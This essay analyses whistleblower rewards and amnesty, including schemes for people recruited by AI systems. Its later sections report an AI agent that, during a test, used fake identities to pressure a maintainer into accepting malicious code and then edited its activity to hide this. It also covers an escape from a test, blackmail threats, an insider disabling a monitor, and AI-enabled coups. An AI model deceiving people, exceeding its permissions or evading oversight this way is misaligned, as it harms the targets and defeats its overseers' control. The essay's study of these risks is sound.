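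Now suppose the authority inspects after 75 percent of complaints and 25 percent of the time when nobody has complained. Complaining then raises the accountant's chance of being punished by only 50 percentage points, so the threatened harm must be $80,000 to outweigh the $40,000 she gains from complaining. When she stays silent, an inspection still happens a quarter of the time and the manager has to carry out the threat, which costs him $20,000 on average. Together with another $25,000 in expected losses from the inspections themselves, this makes the fraud unprofitable.

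| Chance of inspection after a complaint | Chance of inspection after silence | Manager's profit from fraud if he silences her | Manager's profit from fraud if he makes no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $35,000 | −$65,000 |
| 25% | 25% | No threat needed | $10,000 |
| 75% | 25% | −$10,000 | −$40,000 |
| 15% | 5% | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The second row shows that random inspections at the same 25 percent rate would not be enough without the complaints. The paper advises getting witnesses to complain first and then increasing enforcement while keeping inspections equally informative, as the last row illustrates. An authority won't know how much the manager or the accountant stands to gain, so it can start with few inspections, three times as likely after a complaint as after silence. In the example, silencing the accountant would still cost the manager $20,000, more than it would save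 him, so he commits the fraud without threatening her and she complains. Once complaints arrive, the authority can multiply both rates by five, which gives the rates in the third row.

Complaints then stop because there is no fraud to report. They would also stop under the policy in the first row, where the manager has frightened the accountant into silence. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of the amount of fraud, just as the number of confessions is a poor measure of the number of cartels.

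One drawback of the policy is that inspectors have to ignore a quarter of the complaints and visit many honest firms. The policy also depends on retaliation being expensive for the manager. If punishing the accountant after a random visit cost him nothing, the third row would show a profit of $10,000. Random inspections offer little protection against a gang that readily uses violence, which is why informants against the mafia needed new identities.

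A test in Bangladesh suggests that people report more when they have this kind of cover. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), surveyed garment workers by telephone about their managers. For some workers, the system automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. Corrected for the random complaints, reports of physical harassment almost quadrupled from 1.5 percent, and reports of sexual harassment rose nearly as much from 1.8 percent. The survey measured willingness to report harassment but did not test whether managers would behave better as a result.

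### Why people invent reports

A false report is a gamble much like a true one. Let R be the reward, a the chance that the authority believes the report and pays, L the penalty for lying, b the chance of incurring it, and c the cost of writing something plausible. Lying pays if

aR > bL + c.

With a reward of $5 million, a false report with a one in a thousand chance of success is worth $5,000 on average. If a convincing report takes a month of work, few people will fabricate one. If it takes an afternoon and liars face a 1 percent chance of punishment, the penalty has to be nearly $500,000 to deter them.

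*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, by Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, analyses this balance together with the courts' standard of proof. Severe retaliation calls for larger rewards, but these also attract more liars, so the authority needs tougher penalties for false reports too. The model also requires reasonably accurate courts, because tougher penalties would deter honest informants as well if judges often mistook true reports for lies.

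Immunity can tempt people to lie even more than money can. A defendant who faces 20 years in prison has much to gain from a false accusation, and the penalty for perjury may look small by comparison. An accomplice's account is especially hard to check because he knows what really happened and can describe the meetings accurately while changing only who gave the orders.

False testimony from witnesses who stood to gain from it has contributed to wrongful convictions. *The Snitch System*, a 2004 report from Northwestern University's Center on Wrongful Convictions, examined 111 exonerations of people on American death rows. In 51 of them, prosecutors had relied at least partly on witnesses with an incentive to lie, including cellmates hoping for leniency and, in some cases, people who may have been the real killers. These cases show that courts often failed to notice when such a witness was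 lying. They don't show how often such witnesses lie, because the sample leaves out every case in which an informant told the truth.

Juries tend to trust an informant who knows details that seemingly only the culprit could have revealed. In 1988 Leslie White, an inmate in Los Angeles, showed sheriff's deputies how to get such details without meeting the suspect. He called officials from the jail, posed as a policeman or a prosecutor, and collected enough facts about a murder case to invent a believable confession.

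Agreement among several informants can also mislead. Italian police arrested the television presenter Enzo Tortora in 1983 after members of the Camorra accused him of drug trafficking. More informants then accused him too, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The evidence against him included a name in a gangster's address book, which turned out to be "Tortona", with someone else's telephone number beside it. An appeal court acquitted him in 1986.

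### Safeguards, and where they fail

Tortora's case shows why corroboration has to come from a source that the informants can't influence. Once he was in the news, each new accuser could repeat what the others had said and hope for the same benefits. Investigators could check the number in the address book by calling it, without an informant's help. Cartel authorities have an advantage because the cartel's own sales reports and notes existed before anyone thought of immunity.

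Pei and Strulovici (2020) argue in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* that requiring several accusers can even make honest accusations rarer. Suppose a manager may abuse either of two employees, and a court is likely to convict him only if both accuse him. If the punishment is severe, he will avoid giving both a reason to complain. An employee he has abused can then infer that her colleague probably has no complaint and won't support her, leaving her exposed to revenge. An employee he has not abused can infer that her colleague might have a complaint, so a false accusation is more likely to find support. When the punishment is severe enough, accusations reveal almost nothing about guilt.

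*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, suggests reducing the punishment as one remedy. A larger fine strengthened the race to report in the cement makers' example, but a cement maker brings documents, while the employees have only their word. Heavy penalties are therefore safer in schemes that demand physical evidence.

Reward programs try to screen out weak claims by paying only for results. In November 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, awarded more than $11 million to 14 informants in one fraud case. Jarvis (2026), in *CFTC Grants $11M To 14 Whistleblowers In Fraud Case*, reports that the commission refused six others, for reasons including missing documents and information of little significance to the case. Paying for results works well when an informant hands over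 files and leaves investigators to draw their own conclusions, but it is riskier when the case depends on a witness's testimony, because the witness is paid only if the defendant loses.

Agencies seem to use penalties sparingly. In fiscal 2025, the SEC received 27,000 tips and permanently barred five claimants from its program, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Either few informants abuse the program or the SEC rarely finds it worthwhile to pursue those who do.

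Spagnolo favors the first explanation. In *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards*, Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) complain that much of the European debate, including statements by important institutions, has no empirical backing or contradicts independent research. The model of rewards and false reports also starts from the observation that fraudulent claims have not been a major problem in several American programs. Dey and colleagues found that the government joined a larger share of suits when rewards were higher, which supports this view. The requirement for documents, which jailhouse informants never had to meet, supports it too.

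Their argument holds up better for false convictions than for wasted time. An agency that rejects a bad tip punishes nobody, but its staff still have to spend time reading it. The SEC received a large number of tips from two people in fiscal 2025, and according to Arnold & Porter (2024), two people had submitted more than 14,000 the year before. Even if those tips weren't deliberate lies, they could have slowed the SEC's response to everyone else's.

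### When reports cost almost nothing to write

Software projects have the clearest experience of this problem so far. Many pay outsiders who find security flaws, and curl, a widely used program for transferring data, did so for several years. According to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, more than 15 percent of the reports it received used to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent as people sent in long, confident AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

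Stenberg tried several ways to filter reports before he stopped paying for them. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 he announced the end of the bounty program, which closed on February 1.

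Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the worthless reports had all but disappeared by April. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, 15 to 16 percent of them described real vulnerabilities, and almost all showed signs of AI use. In May, according to Willison (2026), Stenberg said that more than one report was arriving each day and that his team was under unprecedented pressure.

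Ending the payments may have driven away people who were only after money. But AI tools were also getting better at finding flaws, and developers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same change, which curl's decision can't explain. The timing therefore doesn't establish how much the bounty was to blame. The episode also shows that even good reports can overwhelm a small team, since each one takes time to check and fix.

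No agency appears to have published a count of AI-written tips about fraud. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that lawyers for whistleblowers see AI causing a surge in tips, but the SEC's total was roughly flat in fiscal 2026. The nearest official figure is the Justice Department's estimate that data miners, outsiders who search public records for signs of fraud, have filed more than 45 percent of relators' suits under the False Claims Act since fiscal 2024, according to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Civil Fraud Section Announces “FOCUS” Initiative, Bolstering FCA Enforcement Capabilities*. Some data miners use AI, but the figure includes those who don't. Bantz (2026), in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, reports concern that the new suits expose more companies to false allegations.

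The department faced a similar problem during the Second World War, when relators copied its criminal indictments and filed them as their own lawsuits. Congress later amended the act to discourage lawsuits by people with no information of their own. This time the department wants to keep the useful outsiders. In April 2026 it invited data miners to explain their methods, and it expects them to understand the relevant rules and consider innocent explanations for an unusual pattern, according to Mondaq's *AI Data Mining Is Changing FCA Enforcement*. For example, a clinic may bill far more than its neighbors because it treats sicker patients.

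Weak False Claims Act cases are also facing stricter treatment. Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has encouraged prosecutors to dismiss more relators' suits. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of an outsider's suit against a pharmacy and a related company. Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Outlines Potential Path To Dismissal Of Outsiders’ Qui Tam Actions* (2026) explains that outsiders can still sue, but the judges would not let them "assume unlawful practices" without specific facts.

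An insider like the accountant can supply such facts, so stricter screening should hurt her less than it hurts a data miner. But fraud tips are harder to check than bug reports. Curl's developers can test a reported flaw by running the code, but investigators have no similar test for what two cement makers said in a secret meeting. AI can also produce a plausible sales report or set of minutes, so a document from the informant is weaker proof than it used to be. Investigators will have to rely more on records that the informant could not have altered, such as those held by banks, phone companies and customers.

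## How people recruited by an AI differ from cartel members

AI systems can hire people. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) post paid tasks for people. Within two weeks it claimed 539,000 registered workers. An AI system with hostile aims could look for recruits there, though few of these workers, if any, work for one.

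### Small jobs from unknown employers

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on February 20. Ninety-nine had come through connections meant for software instead of the ordinary web page. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Two coders read all 303 and sorted the abusive ones into six classes.

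| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts for someone else |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | $10 | Phoning a library to confirm its hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 workers |
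| Getting past login codes | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passwords |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The classes add up to 35 tasks, but the same study's test of screening rules counts 51 abusive ones, so the total is uncertain. Mehta and Deshkumar give a median price of $25 per worker across all tasks on the site, but most of the abusive tasks cost less.

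A programmatic post does not prove that an AI was acting on its own aims, or even that an AI wrote it, because a person can use the same channel. The study has direct evidence of people automating their own frauds, but only suggestive evidence of agents going beyond what their users wanted. In one example, an agent posted a listing for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man in Barcelona at an exact time. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes the listing, which begins "My human David needs someone to meet him". Mehta and Deshkumar's coders marked the task as security-relevant, but it is at least as likely that the agent was only carrying out David's request for a drink.

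The study also covers only the site's first two weeks, and workers had filled very few of the places on offer. Some advertised cases of AI hiring involved more people than they appeared to. In March, for example, an agent hired a man in Mexico to release a captured lobster into the sea, but human operators supervised the whole process, according to Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, a Romanian news report.

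### An agent that invented people to win an argument

The best evidence of an AI pressuring people without being told to comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, went onto the internet and proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

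AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In some, the agent sent people messages and files meant to get them to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm but thought several attempts came close to succeeding.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs it had also misconfigured the task, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could succeed only by breaking the rules. The agent was also trying to complete the exercise AISI had given it rather than pursuing a plan of its own.

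AISI could not tell at first whether the agent thought the maintainer was real. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in a follow-up by AISI and Anthropic in October, Mythos 5 often continued the attack even after testers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, the model began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Its reasoning still tended to treat real targets as simulated, so the replays don't establish what it believed, but they suggest that telling an agent about the people it may harm is not a reliable way to stop it.

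Krook describes another agent that published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Neither agent offered money. Each needed someone's approval and tried to get it by deception or embarrassment.

### Four kinds of recruit

An unwitting gig worker does a task without knowing what it is for. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, describes an agent that someone has told to learn a woman's daily routine. One worker confirms when she leaves a building in the morning, another photographs an address she visits in the afternoon, and a third notes which car is outside a house at night, but none of them learns the whole routine. Human fraudsters already post tasks like these. AISI's agent tried to create unwitting helpers by getting people to approve or run its code, but there is no confirmed case of an AI system hiring gig workers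 for a hostile plan of its own.

A paid accomplice knows that the work is wrong and does it for the money. One of the impersonation tasks on RentAHuman required "discretion and confidentiality at all times", and a related listing from the same poster drew 72 applications. Some people will evidently apply for dubious work from an employer they know nothing about. But the poster used the ordinary web page and was probably human, so an accomplice who knowingly serves an AI's own aims is still hypothetical.

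A committed believer helps because he trusts the AI or thinks it deserves his loyalty. The nearest documented case is alleged in a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who came to believe that Google's chatbot Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). The suit alleges that he went armed to the area around Miami's airport to intercept a truck, which never came. He killed himself a few days later. His family alleges that he was following the chatbot's commands on missions to "liberate" it (Bloomberg Government, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*).

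Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. If a court accepts every allegation, the case would show that a chatbot deepened a man's delusions, and that a person can act on a chatbot's instructions at great risk to himself, without pay. It would not establish that the chatbot had a goal it needed him for.

The insider works at an AI company or a government agency and can do something the AI cannot, such as switching off a monitor or approving a change to its software. The maintainer who refused the malicious code had this kind of authority, though over a much smaller project. An AI might also use threats. Krook cites an experiment in which a system threatened to reveal a user's affair. For now, insider recruitment is best treated as a scenario, though, as with cartels, a successful case might not have come to light.

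The table compares these people with the cement makers. The entries are judgments about typical cases.

| | Cement maker | Gig worker | Paid accomplice | Believer | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows there is a conspiracy | Yes | No | At least in part | Only the AI's version | Usually |
| Knows other members | Yes | No | Rarely | Rarely | Perhaps a colleague |
| Would gain from immunity | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes, if he wants it | Yes |
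| Can lead investigators to the AI | Not applicable | Perhaps | Often | Often | Yes |
| Money can compete with the AI's offer | Sometimes | Easily | Usually | Poorly | Depends on the AI's hold over him |

### What a recruit knows, and what he is guilty of

A cement maker in a cartel knows he is in one, because he has to agree on the price. A gig worker can do his whole part of a conspiracy without knowing it exists, and then he has usually committed no crime. English law calls him an innocent agent. Krook's example is a man who gave his wife a poisoned apple, which she passed to their child. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, because she didn't know the apple was poisoned.

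Immunity is therefore of almost no use to an unwitting worker, and a reward can't make him report something he hasn't noticed. He knows less than the accountant at the cement firm, who had at least seen the secret sales reports. A well-known reward might make him look harder at a strange task, but he would still see only his own part of the scheme.

A worker's position changes once he becomes suspicious. Krook points out that he may be guilty through willful ignorance if he avoids asking questions. If he reports at the first sign of trouble, he is a bystander with a claim to a reward, but if he does three more jobs first, he may have become a participant who needs immunity.

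Krook wants to go further and make workers strictly liable, meaning guilty even without intent, where the risk is common knowledge. This would encourage people to check what they are agreeing to. But a worker who found out afterwards what he had helped do would have a new reason to keep quiet, unless the law also offered him immunity.

The accomplice and the guilty insider are in much the same legal position as the cement firm's sales manager, but they have one advantage. The manager has to worry that his partners will confess before he does, whereas an AI can't apply for leniency or bargain with a prosecutor, because it has no legal personality. The records it leaves can still incriminate its recruits. Krook notes that prosecutors could use chat logs as evidence and that a court can order that the logs be preserved.

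### Why the race weakens and rewards still work

In the earlier example, a cement maker should report once it thinks there is more than about a 27 percent chance that its partner will report. A recruit who deals only with the AI may be unable to make that calculation because he doesn't know whether anyone else is involved, and the AI has good reason to tell him that he is the only one. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a scheme in which one worker opens accounts and a second uses them to impersonate someone, and the two never learn of each other.

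Suppose an AI has 21 accomplices, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it this year, independently of the rest. From the point of view of any one of them, the chance that at least one of the other 20 reports is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

Even then, the report harms him only if investigators can trace him through the AI. If its records would lead them to him half the time, his risk of exposure through someone else is 32 percent, which may be enough to make him confess first. But if he thinks he is the only recruit, he puts that risk at zero and worries only that investigators will find him without an informant's help.

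A reward's appeal does not depend on what he believes about other recruits. Like the accountant, he has to compare the payment with what he would lose by reporting. The AI's risk therefore still grows as it recruits more people. If each accomplice has the same 5 percent chance of reporting, the probability that at least one does is 23 percent with five accomplices and 95 percent with 60. The radio broadcasts drew fighters out of the Lord's Resistance Army in much the same way, one or two at a time.

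These figures are too high if the recruits are alike in some way that keeps all of them quiet. Sixty believers who have heard the same story from the same chatbot may be no more likely to produce an informant than five. The calculation also doesn't apply to workers who don't know they are part of a conspiracy, because they have nothing to report. An AI could hire hundreds of them for less than it would cost to keep one accomplice silent, so keeping workers ignorant is the cheapest way for it to protect itself.

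### Whether an AI could outbid the authorities

Any serious reward would exceed what recruits are paid at present. A worker who earned $10 for checking an address would have a strong reason to accept $1,000 for reporting the job. A more capable system might have much more to spend, from theft or from a business it ran. But like a firm whose employees can claim a bounty, it would have to pay everyone who could report. The AI would need $2 million to match a $100,000 reward for each of 20 accomplices.

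The AI would also have to persuade its recruits that it would pay them. No court enforces a promise to pay for a crime, and experience on RentAHuman gives people little reason to expect payment. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a task required and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Of 37 tasks posters had marked as completed, 35 listed no hired worker. The man who released the lobster said he had received nothing after two days' work. But an AI that needed loyal accomplices could earn a better reputation by paying promptly for months.

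Money may matter less to people recruited by an AI than the attention it gives them. The cartel executives whom Leslie describes took years to become friends, while a chatbot can talk to a lonely person for hours every day. Gavalas first turned to Gemini for comfort during a divorce, according to his family's lawyer. Someone who believes in the AI may see a reward as an insult, much as some of the Afghan teachers did when the payment was for hurting a colleague. If he comes to doubt the AI but thinks he has done too much to go back, immunity might help him more.

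Threats are harder to judge. If an insider reports an AI that has threatened to release his secrets, it may carry out the threat, and a reward doesn't prevent that. A human blackmailer who goes to prison can take revenge later, but an AI that its developer shuts down may not be able to. For this to reassure the insider, he would have to believe that the developer would shut the AI down before it could act.

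### What the report has to reveal

A cartel's sales manager can hand over his notes from secret meetings. A recruit deals with an AI through text or recorded calls, so he often has a full record of his instructions. His copy matters because the AI may alter its own copy, as AISI's agent did. Investigators may also be able to trace a payment. According to the JURIST commentary, RentAHuman paid workers through ordinary card and bank transfers, and only 13 of the tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar collected offered cryptocurrency.

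Such a trail may lead to an account rather than an AI. One programmatic account on RentAHuman posted under three names. The site labelled 300 of the 303 tasks as coming from humans, including all 99 that arrived through programmatic channels. A worker could report an AI system while believing he was exposing an ordinary fraudster, and an investigator who believed the same might arrest the account's owner and leave the system running. An insider can reveal much more, because he may have access to logs that show which model gave the instructions and what else it was doing.

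Finding the AI matters more than proving a crime, because an AI does not pay fines or go to prison. The law can change its recruits' incentives, but the AI will continue until someone who controls it learns what it is doing and restricts it, retrains it or turns it off. When AISI's monitoring raised the alarm, staff stopped all related tests and isolated the machines within an hour. An informant's report would have to make a similar response possible.

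When recruits come forward therefore matters more than it does for cartel members. Most of the first leniency applicants in Gärtner and Zhou's data came forward after their cartel had ended, and the European Commission could still fine the other members. If recruits also waited until their conspiracy had ended, their evidence might help convict accomplices but would come too late to prevent the harm.

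The prospect of informants could still influence an AI that plans ahead, since exposure would stop it from reaching its goal. It might choose a plan that needs three accomplices over one that needs 20, which would be a gain if the smaller plan did less damage. It might also divide the work more finely so that nobody knew enough to inform, or look for ways to do without people.

### Fewer people to defect

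Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for human collaborators altogether. Their main concern is a human leader who uses AI to seize power. They point out that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. Soldiers have often declined to support coups, and corporate whistleblowers make it harder for companies to do wrong unnoticed. If AI systems that obey one person do all this work, the leader no longer has to win anybody over. For example, a company with advanced AI could develop weapons without any employees "who might whistleblow".

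They also describe how a small secret could spread. An executive has replaced his engineers with AI systems, so no engineers are left to notice when he tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, until secretly loyal systems are running in government and the military.

The same reasoning applies when the AI is acting for itself. In the earlier example, 20 accomplices gave a 64 percent chance that at least one would report. If automation cut the number to three, the chance would fall to 14 percent. With no accomplices, it would be zero, however large the reward.

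Davidson and colleagues describe systems far more capable than those of 2025, and they accept that robots must still improve significantly to match people at every task. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that large-scale production could bring this below $1. At that price, a robot would be cheaper than many human accomplices, and a reward would not motivate it.

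AI systems still need people for physical work. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI can run businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock and set the prices, but it hired two full-time workers to run the shop floor. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. They are ordinary employees, not conspirators, but a hostile AI system would need people to do the same kind of work.

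It would also need people who can sign documents and approve decisions. The company's founders had to sign Luna's lease and help with permits, according to SFist (2026). The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that when Luna recommended dismissing a worker, staff at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. An AI working against its developer could not ask the developer to sign for it, so it would have to find someone else to put their name on the lease or the bank account. That person would probably learn more than a gig worker who photographs a building.

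The people an AI still needs may not be the ones who would make good informants. An AI company could automate its engineers and security staff long before anyone automates couriers. That would remove the people who could read the logs and recognize a system that was out of control, and leave people who might know only an address and a delivery time. Rules that require a human signature can keep better-informed witnesses in place, provided the signers have to understand what they approve. The maintainer stopped the malicious code because he had the authority to reject it and examined it before deciding.

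## What an amnesty and reward scheme for recruits would need

Nobody appears to have published a plan to offer amnesty or rewards to people an AI system has recruited. The closest proposals are aimed at AI companies or AI systems.

The website *Extinction Bounties* describes a scheme that Quinn calls fine-insured bounties. Governments would impose enormous fines on anyone who developed dangerously powerful AI, and the first person to expose a violation would receive the whole fine. Developers would have to wonder whether a co-worker or an intern was about to report them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) applies leniency to colluding AI agents. The first agent to stop colluding and hand over its logs would escape sanctions, and later ones would get less leniency.

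*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a related system on simulated and physical robots. Each robot puts down a deposit when it joins, and one that reports collusion receives money from the deposits of those it exposes. This suppressed collusion in these tests, but the paper assumes that every robot maximizes its payoff, so the result is a poor guide to frightened or lonely people. The *Model Amnesty Project* differs in that it would offer amnesty to an AI that had already escaped human control.

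*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is the most detailed work on human informants. It proposes a government office to pay and protect people who expose violations of AI regulations, and it examines 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 to see what such an office should offer. Between 20 and 33 percent of them had been complicit in the wrongdoing, compared with roughly 8 percent of SEC award recipients in fiscal 2025. All 30 cases were famous and successful, so the share among all whistleblowers could be quite different. But the cases are some evidence that participants come forward, even though only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

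Nobody has tested an amnesty and reward scheme for recruits, so any design has to be inferred from experience with cartels, fraud and organized crime. The dollar figures in the examples below are invented.

### What the law offers now

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic dangers. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). An employee who sees a model persuading a colleague to switch off a monitor might struggle to prove a danger that large. Late amendments also narrowed the group of workers who qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

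A 2019 EU directive requires member states to provide safe reporting channels and protect people who use them. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the AI Act builds on this directive and lets people complain to a national regulator called a market surveillance authority. The European Commission's AI Office also has its own reporting channel. These channels don't pay rewards, and they exist mainly for reports that a company has broken the rules, so a courier who can't say who hired her might not think to use one.

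The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be the first American federal law to protect AI workers specifically. It would cover people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

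Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, whose future is uncertain because control of Congress is about to change hands (Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026)). Another draft, the Great American AI Act, includes whistleblower protections but would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). SB 53 could be among those laws.

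Only one of the current American proposals, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay informants. It would reward people who report illegal exports of advanced chips. The Senate passed it unanimously in May (Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026)), but the House has not yet voted on it. Lawfare gives an example of why the government might want such tips. The chipmaker TSMC did not learn that it had apparently made chips for the Chinese company Huawei until an outside research firm examined one, and by then millions had gone to China.

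The reward would be 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which summarizes the House version, adds that the fine must exceed $1 million and that foreigners can claim the reward. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a news report, says that federal employees doing their jobs can't claim it, nor can people with links to terrorism or on sanctions lists. A smuggler is in neither group, so he might be able to collect. But the summaries don't mention immunity, and the evidence he gave could also convict him.

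| Measure | Status | Protection from retaliation | Payment | Immunity for a participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Some AI company employees | None | None |
| EU directive and AI Act | Law | People who report breaches | None | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | AI company staff and contractors | None | None |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate | Employees who report illegal exports | 10–30% of fines | None mentioned |

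Under a 2024 pilot, American prosecutors promise not to charge some guilty informants, but only for listed corporate crimes such as bribery and health care fraud. Someone who had knowingly carried parcels for an AI system would probably get nothing from any of these measures. They might protect the job of an insider at an AI company, but he could still go to prison.

### The recruit's calculation

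Let W be the further pay a recruit expects from the AI. If he stays silent, he also faces an expected penalty of pF. If he reports, he gets immunity and a reward of R, but faces an expected cost of reprisal, rL. Silence is worth W − pF to him and reporting is worth R − rL, so he should report if

R > W − pF + rL.

Suppose a courier has guessed that the parcels she delivers contain stolen equipment, and suppose an insider at an AI company is taking money from an AI to leave a monitor switched off.

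| | Courier | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected further pay (W) | $500 | $2 million |
| Expected penalty for silence (pF) | $200 | $50,000 |
| Expected cost of reprisal (rL) | $1,000 | $300,000 |
| The reward must exceed | $1,300 | $2.25 million |

The formula assumes that recruits who report receive full immunity. Without it, their own evidence could convict them. If the courier faced a 50 percent chance of a conviction that would cost her $10,000, the reward she would need to report would rise by $5,000, from $1,300 to $6,300. If conviction would cost the insider $500,000, the same chance would raise the reward he would need from $2.25 million to $2.5 million. Immunity therefore reduces the courier's required reward by almost four fifths and the insider's by only a tenth.

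Better protection also lowers the courier's price by a larger share than the insider's. Halving the expected cost of reprisal cuts hers from $1,300 to $800, but his only from $2.25 million to $2.1 million. Most of his price is the money he expects from the AI, so an authority might do better to find and freeze the AI's funds than to bid against it.

If a recruit thinks there is only an even chance that the authority will pay, the reward has to double to be equally attractive. A modest reward from an authority with a record of paying promptly can therefore be more attractive than a much larger one that recruits doubt they will receive.

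The formula leaves out conscience, which can matter more than any factor it includes. Beri and Baker found apparent moral motives in at least 87 percent of their cases and financial ones in 27 percent. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The company later backed down. Someone like him might report an AI without a reward, but would also be less likely to have taken its money.

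*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses research on when rewards for reporting misconduct help. Rewards may be unnecessary or even counterproductive when the misconduct offends people's ethics, and a duty to report may then be enough. They have more influence when the misconduct seems minor. A single delivery seems minor, so a reward probably matters more to a courier than to an engineer who can see the whole plan.

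### An offence, and an authority that can forgive it

Immunity has no value to someone who has done nothing illegal. An AI isn't a legal person, so agreeing to help one may not count as a conspiracy, and prosecutors would have to rely on whatever crime the task itself involved. They could charge a recruit who delivered stolen equipment, but they might not be able to charge one who rented a server for an AI that was hiding from its developer.

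Legislators could make it a crime to knowingly help an AI system evade the people responsible for it. They could also require workers who have good reason to suspect an AI is behind a harmful task to tell the authorities within, say, 14 days. This duty would give an innocent worker a reason to report as soon as she became suspicious, before she had done anything that required amnesty. But a strict deadline could discourage anyone who missed it from reporting at all, as the prompt-reporting rule in US antitrust leniency also could. A late report should therefore reduce the worker's reward but not affect her immunity.

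A developer could pay rewards and promise not to enforce its confidentiality agreements, but it can't stop a prosecution. The scheme needs an office whose promises bind every prosecutor who could bring charges, or informants will face the same uncertainty that Birkenfeld did. Foreign recruits are harder to protect, because American prosecutors can't promise immunity in Mexico. Beri and Baker suggest giving S visas, which the United States reserves for informants, to people who report from abroad. That might suit an engineer at a foreign chip factory, but most couriers would not want to emigrate because they reported a delivery.

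The office also has to act fast. The chip bill allows 60 days to open an investigation after a credible report, but an AI could finish its plan or copy itself elsewhere in that time. The office could borrow the marker system from antitrust leniency. A recruit would get provisional immunity in the first call by describing the task and handing over the messages, and would complete the application later. The office would need someone on duty who could reach the AI's developer within the hour.

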